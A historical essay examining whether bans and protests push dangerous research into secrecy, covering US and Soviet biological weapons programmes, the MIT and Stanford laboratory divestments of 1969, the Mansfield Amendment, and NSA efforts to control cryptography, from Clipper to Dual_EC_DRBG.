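No open research had stopped, so strictly speaking there was nothing to displace. But Fort Detrick's staff records are fairly good evidence of whether the military work that Nixon ended continued in secret elsewhere. *Problems Associated With Converting Defense Research Facilities To Meet Different Needs*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists 1,792 civilians in the base's biological programme in November 1969. By December 1971 only 570 remained, of whom 423 ran the base and 147 did research. The Army planned to transfer those 147 to its medical branch. Some of the others moved to Army sites at Dugway and Edgewood, 20 went to the Department of Agriculture, and many resigned, retired or lost their jobs.

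Pine Bluff had about 300 staff, and the Food and Drug Administration wanted all the scientists and most of the others for a centre to test the safety of food and drugs. Fort Detrick was harder to transfer. The health department wanted some of its laboratories but disliked the association with germ warfare, and considered a new name and a separate access road. An Army official offered to end classified research there after 1 July 1971. In October Nixon announced that the site would become a centre for cancer research. It opened in June 1972 with 21 employees and had 193 within three months, according to DeVine, in *Frederick National Laboratory Celebrates 40 Years*. People and buildings were moving from defence work to civilian science, although the government lost most of the specialists in the process.

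The Army destroyed its antipersonnel stocks between May 1971 and May 1972, and the last of its anticrop stocks by February 1973. Spending fell to $11.8 million in fiscal 1973, 38 per cent of the 1969 figure. The remaining work was defensive, and the largest part of it, an Army medical institute at Fort Detrick, had about 461 people in 1977. A secret successor programme of any size would have needed staff and a production plant. The Army's historians described no successor in their account, and because the account was classified when they wrote it, they had less reason to hide one than a press officer would.

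### The toxin the CIA kept

The Central Intelligence Agency did keep some toxins. Since 1952 it had paid a division of Fort Detrick to develop poisons and devices for covert use, and the division held a small stock for it. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated what had become of that stock, and it published the testimony in *Intelligence Activities* (1976). William Colby, the agency's director, testified that staff had found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a little-used storeroom, where the toxins had been for five years.

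Richard Helms, who had run the agency in 1970, recalled giving clear instructions to have the Army destroy the stockpile. A draft memorandum from that February had offered him the alternative of storing the collection with a private laboratory in Baltimore, which would have hidden a state programme in a contractor's building. A middle-ranking branch chief then kept the toxin on his own initiative, because he thought it senseless to destroy something so expensive to isolate. He told Fort Detrick to destroy the agency's material but left out the toxin, which he had already moved.

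Helms called the affair "an aberration", according to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*, but the senators disagreed. The stock was kept in defiance of a presidential order, and it stayed secret because only two or three CIA officers had access to the project at any one time. But it was a leftover stock in an 8-by-10-foot room and involved no research. It came to light because Colby had repeatedly told his staff to report questionable past activities, and an officer who was not directly involved came forward. Public criticism of the intelligence agencies was intense that year, so alarm probably helped to expose the secret in this case.

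### Secret defence work disclosed in 2001

Nixon's exception for defence had the same weakness as Sweden's "protection research", because nobody could prepare a proper defence without a thorough study of attack, as Stimson had told Roosevelt in 1942. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which followed Nixon's decision, banned the weapons but allowed research for protective purposes, and it created no inspectors to judge whether research was protective.

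On 4 September 2001 three New York Times reporters, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad, revealed what the United States had been doing under that exception. They gave a fuller account in their book *Germs*, which the Texas Observer reviewed in *Building the Bio-Bombs*. In the Clear Vision project, the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. In another project, Bacchus, a Pentagon agency had built a small production plant from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. The plant made only harmless organisms. In a third, the Pentagon's intelligence agency planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described.

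Government lawyers considered the projects legal, though some officials had doubts about the bomblet. The United States had not told the other members of the Convention about the projects. Officials told the reporters that the need to protect such secrets was a significant reason the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement on inspections that summer. The secret research therefore weakened the treaty, even if it was defensive.

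Public alarm about research did not cause these projects. Nobody had banned an equivalent civilian programme, and the work began more than twenty-five years after Nixon's decision. Officials were reacting to what Soviet defectors had told them, to Iraq's weapons, and to a Japanese cult that had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But warnings do seem to have drawn the American government further into germ defence, which led to vaccine stockpiles as well as secret laboratories. President Clinton took a particular interest after reading *The Cobra Event*, a 1997 novel about an engineered virus, and asked officials how realistic it was.

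The defensive programme also turned out to be dangerous. In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's medical institute at Fort Detrick, who killed himself before any trial. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel cautioned that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

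### Biopreparat

Soviet work on biological weapons began in the 1920s. Its major expansion came as Moscow signed the 1972 Convention, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's standard 2012 history. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former Soviet scientists and used Communist Party Central Committee papers and declassified Western files.

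The new part of the programme, code-named Ferment, aimed to use genetic engineering to create disease strains that had never existed in nature. Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974 to manage it. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, calls Biopreparat "ostensibly civilian" in its notice of the book. Biopreparat appeared to be an organisation for drugs and vaccines, and some of its institutes did make these, but its main work was secret and military.

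Estimates of the Soviet programme's size are rough. A reviewer quoted on the bookshop Abbey's page for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* wrote that it employed as many as 65,000 people. Ken Alibek, a deputy chief of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, put the peak at about 60,000, around half of them in Biopreparat. Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff together had about 2,100 civilians when Nixon closed them. Even if the Soviet totals are double the true number, the programme was many times larger than the American one.

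Scientists helped persuade the Soviet state to invest. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist in the Academy of Sciences, told the military and the party leadership that Western biologists were learning to alter genes and that the Soviet Union would fall behind in weapons unless it spent heavily. He also wanted money for his field. Soviet genetics had never fully recovered from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genes and had Stalin's support, and the military could pay for laboratories that the Academy could not. Viktor Zhdanov, the virologist who in 1958 had proposed the campaign that eventually eradicated smallpox, led the scientific council that guided the work.

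Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, likewise treats the newly discovered biotechnologies as the driving force. Ovchinnikov could learn about them from scientific journals alone, and the army, which had worked on germs for over forty years, did not need anxious debate in the West to persuade it.

The Soviet case also gives some evidence that secret work can be dangerous. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. For years the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Residents near an American laboratory could complain to a congressman, as the Utah ranchers did, but the people of Sverdlovsk didn't know what the plant did and so had no way to raise the alarm. Leitenberg's testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), adds that Moscow spent decades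 accusing the United States of using germ weapons, and that it made up every accusation. In doing so, it encouraged public alarm about American weapons.

### Did the West set off the Soviet expansion?

Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons as highly unusual and unanticipated. Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, then proposed a treaty covering only those weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971 and then accepted it. A treaty without inspections had few drawbacks for the Soviet Union, and its planners may have seen an opportunity to gain a monopoly on biological weapons.

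Soviet officials do not seem to have believed that the United States had ended its biological weapons programme. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek wrote that his colleagues dismissed Nixon's announcement and thought the Americans had only hidden their programme better. They had reached the same conclusion as people who say that bans only drive research into secret programmes, although protesters played no part in their reasoning. They were wrong about the United States, and the mistake helped them to justify their own programme.

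American intelligence officers made the mistake worse by spreading false stories, some through a double agent, that the United States was still making germ weapons in secret. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas think this deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax production. The Soviet leadership stepped up its work in January 1973, at about the time such reports were arriving. If the two historians are right, the intelligence officers' lies did more to encourage the Soviet programme than any public warning did. If Nixon had kept his weapons, Soviet generals would have had a real American programme to match rather than an imaginary one, so it is hard to see how the renunciation gave them an extra motive.

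The Convention, a treaty between governments, probably did affect the form of the programme by encouraging concealment. Once Moscow had signed, it had a stronger reason to put new institutes behind a civilian front, which also made it easier to buy foreign equipment and read foreign research without suspicion.

The debate over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, came too late to have started Biopreparat. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules graded by risk. By then Ovchinnikov had made his case and Biopreparat existed, though the moratorium may have confirmed to Soviet planners that the technique was powerful.

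The Asilomar scientists said almost nothing about weapons. Berg told Jacobsen that they "didn't discuss biological warfare" (*Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen’s Biological War*, 2026). David Baltimore, another participant, admitted that they had believed, "somewhat naively", that everyone would keep to the treaty. Jacobsen thinks they should have discussed biological warfare. A discussion probably wouldn't have changed Soviet plans, but avoiding the subject didn't keep the idea of such weapons from Moscow either.

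There is also no sign that the moratorium pushed American gene-splicing into military programmes. The moratorium lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. A few years later, government health researchers did run one group of tests at Fort Detrick, because they wanted to use its high-containment laboratory to measure how risky the technique was. They published their results in *Science* in 1979.

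### Shiro Ishii and Ayman al-Zawahiri

People who worry about information hazards (true information that can do harm when it spreads) often cite two men who supposedly took up germ weapons because others had condemned them. The first was Shiro Ishii, a Japanese army doctor. After the gas attacks of the First World War, governments agreed in the 1925 Geneva Protocol not to use chemical weapons or, at Poland's suggestion, bacteriological ones. Ishii is said to have reasoned that nobody would ban a weapon that didn't work. The historian Sheldon Harris tells a version of the story in *Factories of Death* (1994).

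Ishii may well have thought this, but the evidence seems to come mostly from later recollections, and the argument was also convenient for a junior officer who wanted a laboratory. His superiors were slow to accept it, and he got real support only around 1932, after Japan had seized Manchuria, where the army could give him land, money and prisoners. The idea also did not depend on the Protocol, since German agents had used germs against the Allies' horses and livestock in the First World War. The Protocol was a diplomatic text and a rather weak ban, which Japan signed but did not ratify until 1970.

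Ishii's organisation, known as Unit 731, killed some 3,000 prisoners in experiments, and its attacks on Chinese towns killed many more people, with estimates ranging from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. Its biological weapons were unreliable, and in 1942 they infected thousands of Japan's own troops. After the war, American officials secretly protected Ishii from prosecution in return for his data, which is evidence of how much states wanted such research without any encouragement from the public.

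A less famous British case is better evidence that alarm can start a programme. In 1934 the journalist Henry Wickham Steed published a claim that German agents had tested ways of spreading germs in the London and Paris underground railways. Historians have found little to support it, and Germany had no serious programme at the time. British officials were also sceptical, but they asked scientists to study the danger. By 1936 a government committee was working on the problem, and during the Second World War Britain developed its own germ weapons.

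The other well-known example is a memo that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in April 1999. Alan Cullison of the Wall Street Journal found it on a computer he bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled in 2001. Zawahiri told a colleague that al-Qaeda had only become aware of biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. This is much stronger evidence than the story about Ishii, because Zawahiri wrote it at the time, in private, to someone he wanted to persuade. American officials had spent the previous two years warning on television about germ terrorism.

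Al-Qaeda was already looking for weapons of mass destruction, though. A former member testified in 2001 that it had tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s. The warnings seem to have turned its interest towards germs and poisons, probably because Zawahiri was attracted by the claim that they were easy to make. Officials could have warned that the danger was serious without publicising that claim.

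The claim misled him as well. The project began with a budget of a few thousand dollars. Al-Qaeda recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and later a Malaysian with a degree in biochemistry, and they set up a laboratory near Kandahar, which the group abandoned after the American invasion of Afghanistan. A US presidential commission reported in 2005 that the work had been further along than intelligence agencies had realised before the war, but investigators found no sign that al-Qaeda had produced a usable biological weapon.

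## Military research at MIT and Stanford during the Vietnam War

In 1969, protests against the Vietnam War reached university-owned laboratories that designed weapons for the armed forces. Students and professors had more power over these laboratories than outsiders had over Fort Detrick or the Nevada test site, because a university's trustees could close or sell a laboratory. The trustees of MIT and Stanford each gave up one laboratory, and both laboratories continued to work for the military under their own management.

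### Missile guidance at MIT

MIT received $108 million from the Pentagon in one year, more than any other American university, according to Time's *Universities*. Only $17 million of that paid for research on campus, which was not secret. The rest went to two "special laboratories".

The Instrumentation Laboratory, which Charles Stark Draper founded in the 1930s, designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's nuclear missiles. The Harvard Crimson (1969) put the laboratory's Pentagon income at about $27 million, half its budget. *Draper at 25*, the laboratory's official history (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), reports that it employed more than 2,000 people at the height of Apollo, half of them on NASA contracts. Lincoln Laboratory, at an airfield outside Boston, worked on radar, including one that could detect soldiers through jungle leaves. It received an estimated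 $64 million from the Pentagon.

MIT's leaders were uneasy about secret research long before the students were. In the 1950s its president, James Killian, did not want such work on the main campus, and MIT moved some of it to Lincoln Laboratory. MIT's *In the Public Interest* (2002), a faculty report on research secrecy, adds that the university discussed changing or cutting its ties to both laboratories in 1956 and again in 1963, but did neither.

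On 4 March 1969 students and professors stopped their research for a day in protest. The main student group, the Science Action Coordinating Committee, concentrated on the guidance system for Poseidon, a submarine missile that could carry several warheads to separate targets. The students thought it would speed up the arms race. In April they asked MIT's president, Howard Johnson, for a moratorium on all weapons research. Johnson refused, but he appointed a panel of students, professors and laboratory staff under William Pounds, the dean of the business school. MIT accepted no new classified projects while the panel met.

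Many of the activists wanted MIT to keep the laboratories but have the same engineers work on civilian problems. The Pounds panel partly agreed, and in October it recommended more civilian research, closer links with teaching, less secrecy, and a standing committee to review projects. Every member thought Poseidon was unsuitable for a university laboratory now that it was past basic research. They disagreed about vertical take-off aircraft. The majority thought these might speed up travel between cities, while the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the United States would mainly use them to put down rebellions abroad. The faculty voted 450 to 11 to give the recommendations a trial.

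The executive committee of MIT's governing board then barred new work on weapons meant for operational use, but still allowed research that might have defence applications. For a year, a committee under the chemist John Sheehan checked every proposal from both laboratories. It delayed the Instrumentation Laboratory's bid to design the guidance system for Trident, the Navy's next missile.

Conversion needed civilian money, which would have to come from Washington, and the Nixon administration was cutting budgets. Draper opposed the idea and warned that some researchers would leave for better-paid work. In May 1970 Johnson announced that Lincoln could operate under the new rule but the Instrumentation Laboratory, which MIT had renamed the Draper Laboratory that January, could not, so MIT would give it up. MIT kept Lincoln, which received more than twice as much from the Pentagon, because Lincoln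 mostly developed techniques rather than finished weapons.

### Draper Laboratory after MIT

The separation took three years. MIT and the government transferred every contract to the new organisation, with help from John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research. On 1 July 1973 Draper Laboratory became an independent non-profit company. The Navy had already put it in charge of Trident's guidance system in 1971, while it was still legally a division of MIT. Trident entered service in 1979, and Draper's engineers went on to work on its more accurate successor and on the MX, an Air Force missile that could carry up to ten warheads.

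The laboratory's staff and revenue grew through the 1970s and into the 1980s. In 1988 it employed slightly more than 2,000 people, about as many as during Apollo, but a larger share of them probably worked on weapons because the Moon landings were over. The protests had not caused any comparable fall in staff to the one that followed the end of the Cold War, when the number dropped to 1,104 by 1995.

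Independence also benefited the laboratory, because managers no longer needed MIT's approval and could charge a fee on contracts to spend on research they chose. Morgan and colleagues were celebrating the anniversary of the split, so they may make it sound smoother than it was, but the list of missiles is hard to dispute.

### Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute

Stanford's secret research became an issue in 1966, when the university admitted that its electronics laboratories had been running a surveillance study for the CIA for eight years. Frederick Terman, who had recently retired as provost, defended such contracts on the grounds that academic freedom included a professor's freedom to do secret work. He also said that Harvard banned classified research but let its professors do it as consultants or in joint programmes with MIT. If he was right, Harvard's ban had moved some of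 the work into outside arrangements instead of ending it.

The larger target was the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which the university had founded in 1946 to do research for industry. According to Leslie's *The Cold War and American Science* (1993), SRI lost money until a new director sought military contracts. By 1968 it had 1,500 professional staff and contract revenue of $64 million. In 1969 it held $28.7 million in military contracts, compared with the university's $16.4 million. Its projects included work on chemical weapons and on counterinsurgency (suppressing guerrilla movements) in Thailand.

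In April 1969 a coalition of protesters demanded that Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) end all classified research, and all research on chemical warfare and counterinsurgency, classified or not. On 9 April students occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory, where most of the university's classified work took place, and stayed for nine days. They used its printing shop to publish their own research guidelines, which also called for Stanford and SRI to become a centre of research for peaceful purposes. Altenberg reproduces the guidelines in *A3M (April Third Movement), Stanford University*.

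They got the halt at least on campus, where the academic senate adopted rules on 24 April that effectively ended classified research and disqualified about $2 million of contracts. In May the trustees voted to separate the university from SRI. Most members of a faculty and student committee had wanted conditions that would keep SRI out of chemical weapons and counterinsurgency, but the trustees attached none, arguing that special restrictions would cripple a first-rate institute. The terms, which the trustees announced in January 1970, required SRI to pay Stanford 1 per cent of its revenue a year for its independence, up to a total of $25 million. Stanford would therefore keep earning money from SRI's defence contracts after giving up any say over them.

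Stanford also provides a record of people and money moving, which is rare in this history. When one of its electronics laboratories closed in autumn 1969, twenty-five of the staff left for SRI, taking $800,000 in contracts, and six others started businesses. If all of those contracts were classified, about 40 per cent of the work that the university had stopped moved to SRI within months.

By the rule given earlier, that work would have had to become two and a half times as dangerous at SRI to outweigh the work that ended. This is hard to believe, because the same people were doing the work under the same secrecy rules a few miles away. But the military may have bought some of the remaining 60 per cent from other contractors, which Stanford's records would not show.

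### How much oversight the universities gave up

The armed forces already paid for the work at both universities, and much of it was already secret, so neither case is strictly displacement. Both are closer to replacement, although at MIT the same supplier continued under a new owner. The government would almost certainly have obtained its missile guidance without Draper, because the Navy had given its submarine missiles the highest priority since the 1950s.

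MIT had little supervision of dangerous work to lose, although critics of the protests can still argue that the universities gave up a chance to provide it. Time reported in 1969 that administrators had "virtually no control" over which projects the special laboratories took on. Sheehan's committee had some control, but the committee existed only because of the protests and had less than a year to exercise that control over missile work. If MIT had kept both the committee and the laboratory, the committee might have rejected Trident. The Navy could then have hired another contractor, and Draper's engineers could have followed the contract, as Stanford's did.

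The critics have a better argument about SRI, because Stanford owned the institute and could have sold it with conditions. Some committee members thought such conditions were too vague to enforce. That may be true for "morally offensive" research in general, but it is less convincing for chemical weapons.

The Draper Laboratory remained visible to the public after it left the university. It stayed in Cambridge, close to MIT, and a group of protesters demonstrated there regularly from 1973. In 1983 the city voted on whether to become a nuclear-free zone, which would have threatened the laboratory's missile work. Draper's supporters raised money from all over the country and defeated the proposal by 60 per cent to 40. Unlike the people of Sverdlovsk, the laboratory's opponents knew enough about its work to force a vote on it.

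The protesters could answer the charge that they had only moved the work by arguing that a university need not lend its name and its students to weapons research just because somebody else will do it. Secrecy is also bad for teaching, whatever the research is for. Johnson remembered being surprised, as a newcomer to MIT, to learn that some students' theses were classified. MIT now requires special permission for any classified project on campus, and reported in 2002 that it had granted none since 1975.

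However, the separation was far from complete. In the 25 years after 1973, 725 MIT graduate students finished their degrees while doing research at Draper. The 2002 report recommended closer ties with the laboratory, partly so that professors who needed secret documents would have somewhere to read them.

People who objected mainly to secrecy on campus got most of what they wanted, but those who wanted fewer weapons got very little. Some of the radicals had predicted this, including a minority of Stanford's committee who opposed selling SRI on any terms because a sale would leave its research unchanged. Decades later, employees protesting against military contracts at technology companies faced the same problem.

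### The Mansfield Amendment

Congress meanwhile tried to separate universities from the military by restricting the Pentagon's research funding. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, thought American scientists depended too heavily on the Pentagon. By his figures, the Pentagon planned to spend $311 million on university-style basic research in fiscal 1970, compared with $277 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency for science. Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* reports that he wanted to cut the Pentagon's share to a quarter of the NSF's. A law of November 1969, usually called the Mansfield Amendment, barred the Pentagon from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

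The immediate effect was small. The armed services reviewed about 6,600 projects and disqualified 434, according to GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*. The disqualified projects accounted for $8.8 million, about 2 per cent of that year's research budget. The Navy dropped a 14-year study of tooth decay, reasoning that most sailors didn't serve long enough for it to matter. The Air Force dropped 26 projects in nuclear physics, and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency disqualified none.

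Officials could often save a project by describing it differently. In *A Conversation with Dorothy Gilford* (2007), Gilford, who had managed the Navy's funding for mathematics, recalled that she made sure every request from her division included a statement of military relevance. The rule was meant to get the military out of pure science, but it led officials to label some pure science as military. In October 1970 Congress weakened the rule to require only a "potential" relationship to a military function, as judged by the secretary of defence. Mansfield thought this was worse than having no rule.

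Pentagon funding for universities fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, *Retreating from Science*, 2026). General budget cuts and the political mood must have mattered more than the wording of a law whose strict form lasted only a year. Civilian agencies did not make up the difference. Between 1969 and 1970, the NSF's support rose by $16.2 million, while support from the other three agencies that funded university physics fell by $51.3 million (Physics Today, *Prospects for physics support continue to deteriorate*). *William A. Bardeen* (2026), an account of the physicist's life, describes a scramble for civilian grants and a shortage of university posts.

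The military's withdrawal of funding from a great deal of open research is a much broader test of the displacement claim than two laboratories can offer. If such work simply moves, it should have turned up in defence companies and military laboratories. Gross and colleagues found that young scientists with Pentagon funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and that many went into industry. In the fields that lost the most funding, defence patents that drew on science increased at first, which may reflect some displacement, but declined in the long run. Fewer people with doctorates also went to work for the defence industry. Patents are an imperfect measure of secret work, but the fall in doctoral recruits is harder to reconcile with displacement.

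Foster had warned Mansfield in 1969 that moving university research into industrial or military laboratories would cost more and produce worse science. After the war the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a study group to find ways to "rekindle" university scientists' interest in defence. This suggests that the Pentagon had not been able to replace them.

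## Cryptography and the NSA, 1975 to 2013

In 1969 students at MIT and Stanford tried to get secret research off campus. Less than a decade later, researchers at the same two universities were openly publishing work on codes that the National Security Agency (NSA) would have preferred to keep secret. The public alarm was mostly about the agency's attempts to control civilian cryptography, and only the government feared the research itself. The agency lost most of the public arguments. In 2013 leaked documents showed that it had gone on to weaken encryption covertly.

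### Two discoveries of the same idea

Public-key cryptography lets people send each other secret messages without first agreeing on a shared key. Each person publishes a key that anyone can use to scramble a message to them, and keeps a second, private key to unscramble it.

James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed the idea of public-key cryptography in 1970. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson soon found practical methods, but GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, according to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the same idea in November 1976 without knowing about the British work. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised the RSA system, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. They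 offered a copy of their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for one, as Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts.

The classified research came before the public research. Public protest had not pushed Ellis into secret work, since he already worked at GCHQ. Secrecy gave the agency a lead of only about six years before academics found the idea independently.

The NSA admitted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, but it still regarded their technique as classified. It had earlier missed a chance to interfere with RSA, when the NSF sent it Rivest's grant proposal for comment. The NSA's reviewers approved the proposal because the wording was too general for them to see what he might do with the money.

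### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published many of the new papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that publishing cryptography research without a licence might break arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA.

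Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer whether he and his students could go to prison. The lawyer thought publication was legal. He said Stanford would defend them if the government prosecuted, but couldn't go to jail for them. He advised against letting the students speak, because a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. On 10 October two of the students stood on the stage at Cornell while Hellman presented their papers, and the government took no action.

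A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), a classified history that the NSA later released, agrees. But it also records that the agency had been looking for a way to stop cryptography from becoming public, and that Meyer's reading of the export rules was one of several ideas under discussion. His letter was unauthorised, but it expressed a fairly common wish among his colleagues.

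The next two attempts were official. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor there, had invented. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida not to disclose the device's principles to anyone except federal agents, and warned that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he did. The office did not justify the order, say how long it would last or explain how to appeal, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982).

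The other order covered a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radios, which Carl Nicolai and his partners planned to sell for about $100. Time reported that the NSA had first offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work. They refused both. Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) includes a reader's extract from an internal NSA account of what happened next. The agency's research and communications security staff opposed an order because the scrambler used techniques that anyone could already read about, but its eavesdropping staff wanted one. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, chose to "err on the side of national security".

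Officials used the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government order private inventors who apply for a patent to keep their inventions secret. The Act is an exception to the general rule that officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls. Under the Act, officials who fear the effects of private research can make it secret even when there is no public alarm.

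In this case public alarm had the opposite effect. The inventors protested, newspapers took up the story, and the government lifted Davida's secrecy order in June 1978 and Nicolai's that October. These results were unusual, and most inventors under secrecy orders never made the news. According to a report by the U.S. Congress, between 4,100 and 5,100 orders were in force at any one time during the previous two decades.

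### Inman's warnings and the review scheme

Inman first sought a new law. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could hold back sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison terms of up to five years for people who disobeyed. Congress and the Carter administration wanted less Pentagon control over business and universities, and the bill did not advance.

In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He warned of "a very real and critical danger" that open discussion of cryptology would damage the government's ability to eavesdrop and to protect its own secrets (quoted in a later lecture by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL). He also visited university critics. At Berkeley he and the faculty talked past each other for an hour, until a vice-chancellor asked his colleagues to suppose Inman was telling the truth and say what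 they would do about it.

The agency also tried to fund open research itself. In 1980 Inman told the NSF that publishing the probable results of proposals from Adleman and Rivest would harm national security, and suggested that they ask the NSA for money instead. Adleman feared that the agency would classify his work. The NSF funded both projects after adding a clause on reporting results that might need classification. MIT negotiated a milder version of the clause.

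The American Council on Education, an association of universities, then set up a group of nine people that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. In 1981 the group rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary compromise in which authors would send papers on cryptography to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The NSA could ask for changes or a delay, and an author who objected could appeal to a committee of five, two of whom the agency would choose. Nobody had to submit a paper or obey a request. Only Davida voted against the scheme, fearing that it would lead to a compulsory one.

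By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under this system of prepublication review. It thought two had implications for national security, and it resolved both cases with the authors. The field then published fewer than 100 papers a year, so a fairly large share must have gone through review. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper could slip through, because journals received each manuscript at the same time as the agency.

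Johnson describes the scheme as less of a threat to free speech than its critics had feared. The NSA once even helped Shamir get a secrecy order on a patent application lifted. The scheme lasted about a decade, and Inman recalled that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The NSA could reach an understanding with a few dozen researchers who mostly knew each other, but not with thousands of programmers around the world.

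Cryptography research continued outside the NSA during these years. The agency set up its own programme of unclassified grants and made the first award in fiscal 1982. Hellman was one of the first applicants. Although a defence agency was now funding some of the open research, the researchers could publish it.

### The Clipper chip

By the early 1990s ordinary computers could run strong encryption, and in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free encryption program. Police and intelligence officials feared they would no longer be able to read what they intercepted. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, for use in telephones.

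The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, which remained classified. The chip would encrypt calls well enough to stop a business rival or a criminal from listening. But each chip contained a unique key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of it. At the start of a call, the chip would send a block of data called the law enforcement access field, which contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's key. Agents with legal authority could obtain both halves of the chip's key, decrypt the key for the call and listen.

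The Clipper scheme was voluntary, but its opponents suspected that it would become mandatory. They included Senators John Ashcroft and John Kerry, the television preacher Pat Robertson, computer companies and the American Civil Liberties Union. They argued that Clipper would violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and would hurt American firms abroad, because few foreign customers would want a product that the US government could unlock.

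In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the chip's encryption without giving the government access. A receiving chip would not work unless the access field passed a check, but the check was only 16 bits long, so any random field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze's computer could try random fields until one worked, which took about 42 minutes on average. The government's strong cipher would still protect the two users' messages, but an agent who opened the access field would find nonsense, which undermined the government's reason for offering the encryption. A 42-minute wait would spoil most telephone calls but matter much less for e-mail or stored files.

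The White House backed down by 1996, and the remaining dispute was over exports. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies generally had to weaken the versions they sold abroad. A March 1994 study had counted some 1,952 encryption products in 33 countries, so the rules were keeping American products out of a market that foreign firms could supply. In January 2000, after court challenges and years of industry lobbying, the government let companies export most retail encryption of any strength after a one-time review.

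### Bullrun and Dual_EC_DRBG

On 5 September 2013 three news organisations published an account of the NSA's work against encryption, based on files from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. Ball, Borger and colleagues reported in *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* that the agency had spent billions of dollars on this work since 2000. A highly classified programme called Bullrun covered its ability to read encrypted traffic. Much of the work was ordinary code-breaking or hacking. But the NSA also spent more than $250 million a year on a project to influence the design of commercial products and make them "exploitable", with or without the maker's cooperation.

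One target was a public standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, publishes encryption methods that companies around the world adopt. In June 2006 it approved four ways to generate random numbers for encryption. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and had a weakness that its designers had very probably built in deliberately.

Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. Dual_EC_DRBG produces its numbers from two published points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret internal number, s. Multiplying a point by a number gives another point on the curve, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards and find the number. Each round has two steps:

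1. The generator multiplies P by s, and the horizontal coordinate of the result becomes the new s.
2. It multiplies Q by the new s, drops 16 bits from the horizontal coordinate of that point and releases the rest as random output.

Suppose the person who chose the two points knows a number k such that P = k × Q. They can recover the point s × Q from one output by trying the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. Multiplying that point by k gives k × s × Q, which equals s × P, and the horizontal coordinate of s × P is the next value of s. They can then predict all the generator's later output. The output would look much more secure to anyone who doesn't know k.

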